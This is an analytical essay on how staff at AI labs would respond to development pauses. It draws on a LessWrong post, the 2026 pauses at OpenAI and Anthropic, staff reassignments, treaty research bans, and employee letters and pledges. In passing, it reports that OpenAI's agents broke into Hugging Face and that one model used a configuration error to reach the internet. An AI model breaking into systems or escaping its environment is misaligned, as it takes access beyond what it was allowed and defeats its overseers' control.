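*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a company may avoid pausing because it fears losing its capabilities researchers. The people who train frontier models tend to have high status and long tenure, so they could rally colleagues against a pause. The author would not be surprised by a backlash as large as the one in November 2023, when most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave after the board fired Sam Altman. Researchers who left would take their knowledge to competitors, and more labs might then reach the capability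 level that led the first one to pause.

The author, who admits to knowing almost nothing about how the labs are run, suggests that a company could give staff early warning, perhaps through an internal prediction market on the chance of a pause. It could also keep an up-to-date plan of who would do what, offer unhappy employees paid leave, for several years if necessary, and agree with other companies to pause together. In the comments, one reader proposed giving every employee a "pause role", a project or team to join if development stopped. Another wanted labs to pay staff in money rather than shares, which could lose much of their value in a pause.

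The reader who suggested pause roles said that large companies rarely change direction within weeks unless something forces them to, as Covid did. They added that detailed planning would be difficult because the right safety projects would depend on what caused the pause. Another commenter replied that such changes are easier than they seem. Software companies often move people between very different teams, and the engineers who keep servers running or clean data may not mind what the servers and data are for. Only the researchers would need new projects, and good researchers probably already have ideas about safety.

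One commenter objected that a paused company would give up its lead and spend its savings on idle staff, while tens of thousands of newcomers learned to do their jobs elsewhere. The wages look affordable. A year's leave for 1,000 researchers at $1 million each would cost $1 billion, and Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But the company also had around $450 billion of cloud-computing contracts to pay for over seven to ten years, most of which it couldn't cancel. Those contracts come to $45 billion to $64 billion a year, far more than the researchers' wages, though a paused lab could still use many of the computers to serve customers.

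The objection about newcomers is harder to answer. Paid leave keeps expertise from competitors only while that expertise is scarce, and it will become less scarce as more people enter the field and AI systems do more of the research. Paid leave is therefore more useful in a one-year pause than in a ten-year one.

### What staff did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tested the argument on a small scale. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that this pause had lasted two weeks and that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI was moving its safety and alignment experiments to more secure computers before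 other work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and product work continued.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company restarted on 1 October, 11 days later, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. It did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

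Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, and could postpone it further if it was not satisfied with its security and alignment work by then. Mynavi News reported in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) that small-scale research continued.

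| Company | What stopped | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Other research, customer products |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Security tests, among other work |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Small-scale research, safety work |

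Anthropic also used something like pause roles. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from its reinforcement-learning, pretraining and inference teams, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. Earlier in the year, it had reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

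The moves announced in November involve about 3 per cent of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees. But they probably double the company's safety staff, which Glass.ai counted at 119, and they equal about a year's growth in the whole technical safety field. A lab can apparently move people into safety-related work much faster than nonprofits can hire them, partly because it already knows them and can move their managers too. However, many of the new jobs are in security rather than alignment research, and Anthropic could move people back once training resumes.

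Nobody seems to have published departure rates for either company, so we can't tell whether the pauses made more people leave. The named departures don't show an obvious wave. Besides Johannes Heidecke, they include Joshua Achiam, who had led safety-related teams at OpenAI and announced in July that he was leaving after nearly nine years. He said he had been considering it for some time and could work on AI safety from outside a frontier lab, according to Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va* (2026). In the week before OpenAI disclosed its August pause, two senior commercial executives announced that they were leaving. Infobae's *Cómo el temor a una IA fuera de control* (2026) cautions that people left OpenAI for many reasons, including closed projects, illness and new opportunities.

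OpenAI attributed the October dismissals to the handling of sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), so the dismissals are not evidence of whether a pause makes people want to leave.

### Why short pauses reveal little

These pauses gave staff few reasons to leave. Researchers kept their salaries and expected to resume within weeks, less time than many people need to find a job. OpenAI wrote that its August pause "did not halt all research", so much of the staff had other work to do. Investors did not punish Anthropic for its delay either. Its shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, were up 8 per cent as the news came out, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026).

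A researcher who started looking for another job in September might not leave until the following year, so the figures might not yet show any rise in departures.

OpenAI's decisions earlier in 2026 to end lines of research or deny them resources are a better guide to a long pause. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, wanted to develop models that keep learning after training. He left in January after the company repeatedly refused him more computing power, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Senior Talent Exodus as Focus Shifts Sharply Toward ChatGPT*. In April, Bill Peebles left a few weeks after OpenAI closed Sora, the video generator he led. The Indian Express' *OpenAI sees executive departures amid enterprise pivot, pullback from ‘side quests’* (2026) reports that Kevin Weil left as the company dissolved his science group into other research teams.

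All three could presumably have taken other jobs at OpenAI. Their departures suggest that some capabilities researchers will leave a well-paid job when they lose the work they care about, as the LessWrong author feared. But they are only three people, all senior, and journalists rarely report on engineers who stay and join another team.

A cautious company may attract staff as well as lose them. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that candidates may give this reason because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Even sincere recruits joined a company that was still building frontier models, so they might not find it as attractive during a pause of several years.

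A halt would change much less for alignment researchers at the paused company. OpenAI decided to move alignment experiments to secure computers first, which suggests that a paused lab may prioritize this work because it needs better safeguards before it can restart. These researchers would have more reason to leave if the company used the pause to shift people into product work instead. For safety researchers elsewhere, the main change might be having one fewer new model to test.

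Anthropic's stock-market filing supports the claim that companies have reasons to avoid long pauses. In it, the company warned that delays in training could postpone revenue and let competitors get ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause* (2026). The warning is about falling behind rather than losing staff, but a company that fell behind would probably also find it harder to keep ambitious researchers.

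### Length, notice and exemptions in a national pause

The nearest thing to a serious American proposal for a pause comes from Amodei, and it is much milder. He thinks a complete halt would be hard to achieve and undesirable. He wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and to let the regulator extend the wait. The regulator could also stop a company from training or using a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

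A 90-day pause should lead hardly anyone to move abroad. Suppose a capabilities researcher values a job at a foreign lab at $200,000 a year more than the best permitted job at home, counting both the pay and how interesting the work is. If moving there and back costs $300,000, the move is worthwhile only if the pause lasts longer than 18 months. In 90 days, the researcher would gain only about $49,000.

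Extensions complicate the choice. If the regulator has the same chance *p* of extending the wait at the end of each 90-day period, its expected total length is:

**90 ÷ (1 − p) days**

The expected length is 180 days if each extension has a 50 per cent chance, and 900 days, or about two and a half years, if each has a 90 per cent chance. The researcher in the example would have a reason to move once the chance seemed above about 84 per cent. A pause that the government renews every three months could therefore keep people at home for longer than an announced pause of the same total length, as long as they keep expecting it to end. It could also leave them unable to plan, and some might take a permanent job outside AI to escape the uncertainty.

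The length of a pause would also affect what foreign labs could offer. Mathur reports Amodei's view that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. The most advanced work would probably still be in the United States after a 90-day pause, but it could well be abroad after two years. Foreign jobs would then become more attractive to capabilities researchers and to the few alignment researchers who want to study the newest models.

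Advance notice would mainly help researchers whose jobs would end. Six months' notice would give a foreign researcher far longer to find a sponsor than the usual 60 days after losing a job. Funders could prepare posts, and safety organisations could run trials before hundreds of applications arrived. But a lab could also use the six months to finish a large training run, move a team to a foreign office or persuade politicians to drop the law.

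President Bush's stem-cell policy took effect without notice, which prevented a rush to create new stem-cell lines, but uncertainty had already persuaded Roger Pedersen to leave the United States. A government might avoid both a rush and departures by stopping the largest AI training runs immediately while giving companies months to reorganise their staff.

An exemption for safety research would probably matter more to alignment researchers than how long the pause lasted or how much notice they got. Interpretability researchers at a lab might lose access to the models they study if there were no exemption. If they were exempt, they might even have more computing power than before, because nobody else could use it for frontier training. They could then keep working at the lab with the same colleagues, and would have little reason to consider moving to London or working at a bank.

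Anthropic is testing a small version of such an exemption. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, researchers may not use the model to improve the next one. They may still use it for safety and security research if the company has found it safe enough for internal use. The exemption depends on what people use the model for, so somebody has to decide whether a given experiment is about safety. A limit on computing power would be easier to enforce, but it would treat safety and commercial experiments alike.

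A broad exemption would also lead some capabilities researchers to move into safety, because it would be the only way left to work with frontier models. This could bring excellent engineers into the field, along with people who mainly wanted to continue their old research under a new name. Safety researchers at nonprofits would lose nothing directly, but they might have to compete with the newcomers for grants and staff unless the labs paid for the newcomers' work.

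One commenter on the LessWrong post predicted that governments would nationalise the labs, forbid AI researchers to emigrate or work for anyone else, and push ahead with military uses. This would not be a pause, and it would keep both capabilities and alignment researchers in the country by force. China's travel controls are a mild form of this.

### Which research an international halt would restrict

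*Article VIII* from *If Anyone Builds It* is a treaty text closely related to MIRI's draft. Like that draft, it restricts research into training methods and AI chips, and it also restricts research into AI that does not rely on machine learning. An international agency would classify each activity as either controlled or banned. Researchers could continue controlled work if governments monitored it and made it available to the agency for review. Nobody could do, fund, teach, host or publish banned work.

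The article has no exemption for safety research. Whatever the researcher's purpose, it restricts a better method for creating frontier models if the method would improve the models' abilities or make AI cheaper to develop or use. Much of alignment research would still be allowed, because measuring whether a model lies does not improve how models are built, and studying a model's internal workings usually doesn't either.

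Research on human feedback is more likely to fall under the restriction. A method that stops a model from cheating on programming tasks makes it both safer and better at programming. The agents in Anthropic's automated-research experiment looked for methods that improved a model's behaviour while preserving its other abilities. Such a method could fall outside the restriction if it didn't also improve those abilities, but the researcher can't always know whether it will before running the experiment.

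A pause could also restrict some theorists. A researcher who thinks machine learning can never be made safe might try to design a different kind of AI, but that work is on the restricted list even if nobody has built a working system.

The distinction between controlled and banned work is therefore critical for alignment researchers. If the agency classed promising safety methods as controlled, researchers could keep working on them with more paperwork. The agency would answer their questions about the boundary and could move it as conditions changed. But a three-month review would use up an entire fellowship of the kind MATS runs, and early-career researchers might switch to evaluations or leave for another field rather than wait. Large institutes could pay for lawyers and secure computers more easily than small nonprofits could, so the people who continued this work would probably be concentrated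 at fewer employers.

### Interviews and monitoring

Governments would also need to detect banned research done in secret. If Anyone Builds It proposes, in Article IX, that each country set up an agency to punish violations and stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields. A researcher who accidentally discovered a restricted method could report it through a secure channel, and the agency would keep it from spreading.

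The article lists three further measures that the international agency "could" use. Its officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or who now work in adjacent areas, track where these people live and work, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI labs. The agency would report what it learned to the treaty's executive council while trying to protect personal and national secrets.

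Monitoring would make it harder for capabilities researchers to join a secret project. An engineer who moved from a lab to a bank would have ordinary employment records, but one who disappeared would attract attention. Monitoring would also give the governments involved better data than anyone has had on where displaced scientists go.

Monitoring could have the opposite effect on alignment researchers. They work in an adjacent area, so officials could interview and track them for as long as they stayed in it. Someone who already had doubts about the field might leave to avoid the monitoring, although the article's wording would also cover former capabilities researchers wherever they went. A government that wanted alignment researchers to stay should therefore offer them something in return, such as secure funding or access to models that nobody else could study.

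These rules would restrict people who have done nothing wrong. A researcher who trained models when it was legal might have to explain every change of job for decades. The ban on publishing and teaching would also raise a First Amendment problem in the United States. American law has treated some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone who never worked for the government. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine called *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such secrecy is constitutional. A ban on AI research would affect far more people than the nuclear rules did.

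Governments already restrict research they consider dangerous, and supporters can cite this as a precedent. The treaty text mentions hundreds of secrecy orders on patents related to cryptography, a field that still grew into a large academic subject and an industry. But most cryptographers never received such an order, whereas the draft treaty would cover the main methods of a whole industry. Reviewers would also sometimes ban useful work by mistake. A cheaper way to run language models could help hospitals as well as people who wanted to build superintelligence, and alignment research would lose any ideas that came from the banned work.

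How much these losses matter depends on how dangerous frontier AI is. A person who thinks it would probably kill everyone can accept losing a lot of research and some liberty. But someone who puts the risk below 1 per cent will find interviews and tracking excessive, and an alignment researcher with that view might leave the field on principle.

### What lab employees say they would accept

In July 2026, more than a thousand people at AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the American government to back international work on technical and regulatory tools for slowing automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The letter argues that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). It does not ask for an immediate pause; the tools are for use if slowing down ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026,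 *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The people who signed on the first day included 533 at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, according to a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*. Even if all 373 safety staff in Glass.ai's count had signed, about 680 of the 1,054 signatories at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would work on something other than safety. Some were recruiters or sales staff, but the list also includes OpenAI's leads for pretraining data and pretraining systems. A coordinated slowdown therefore has some support among the people whose work it would interrupt.

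Frontier lab employees gave up little by signing the open letter. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording. Signatories did not have to promise to stop work or accept lower pay. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 remained anonymous.

The signatories also acknowledged that no single lab could slow down alone without falling behind, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This fits the LessWrong argument. Employees who would resist a pause at their own company might accept one that covered every company, because competitors would have to stop too, leaving the employees nowhere better to go.

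Josh Engels, Bilal Chughtai, Jacob Coxon and Robert O'Callahan signed the letter and later resigned from their labs, all by the autumn. They are a tiny fraction of the signatories, and most of the others apparently stayed in their jobs.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, from earlier in 2026, proposed a pledge with a stronger commitment. Each person who signed would agree to stop capabilities work for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier lab also signed. They could take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The organisers would keep names secret until enough people had signed, but would publish the number of signatories at each lab without naming the lab.

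The pledge would take effect only if every lab on the list had at least N signatories, which protects people from being the only ones to stop. It also makes the pledge easy to block, because if N were 100 and one lab had only 99 signatories, nobody at any lab would have to do anything. The proposed list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and Chinese employees might face government scrutiny for joining. Leaving out the Chinese labs would make the threshold easier to reach, but some Western researchers might then refuse to sign.

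Even a successful pledge would be risky for individuals. An employer could dismiss people who walked out, and dismissed workers on H-1B visas would have to find a new sponsor quickly. Some researchers have too little cash to go without pay for months. A commenter suggested that progress might depend more on computing power than on researchers, in which case a walkout would achieve less.

The author had not chosen values for N and K, and proposed a survey to find out what employees would accept. Nobody seems to have run that survey or opened the pledge for signatures. Asking lab staff how long they would stop, at what pay, and what they would do instead would give much better evidence about their outside options than another open letter.

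### Likely destinations under each kind of pause

The entries below are judgements based on the evidence so far. They assume a pause of at least a year, because most people would probably stay in their current jobs through a shorter one.

| Pause | Group | Likeliest destination | Main reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Capabilities researchers | Competing labs in the same country, with some moving to safety or product work at the same company | Competitors offer the same work and similar pay | Medium |
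| One company | Alignment researchers at that lab | The same lab | The lab needs their work before it can restart | High |
| One company | Safety researchers outside the labs | Their present jobs | Their funding and topics hardly change | High |
| One country | Capabilities researchers | Permitted AI work or other technical jobs at home, with a minority going abroad | Most have homes and families there, but the forbidden work is legal elsewhere | Medium |
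| One country | Alignment researchers at labs | Safety work at home, if the law exempts it | They can continue legally, and few foreign labs seem to be recruiting them | Medium |
| One country | Safety researchers outside the labs | Their present jobs | Their employers can continue, though donors may have less money | Medium to high |
| Nearly all countries | Capabilities researchers | Other technical jobs at home, with some joining safety research | No lawful employer can offer the old work, and safety organisations can hire only some of them | Medium |
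| Nearly all countries | Alignment researchers at labs | Funded safety posts at home | Outside pay falls, but the outcome depends on funding and on which methods remain legal | Low to medium |
| Nearly all countries | Safety researchers outside the labs | Their present jobs, with some leaving during a long halt | The work remains useful, but urgency and funding may fade | Medium |
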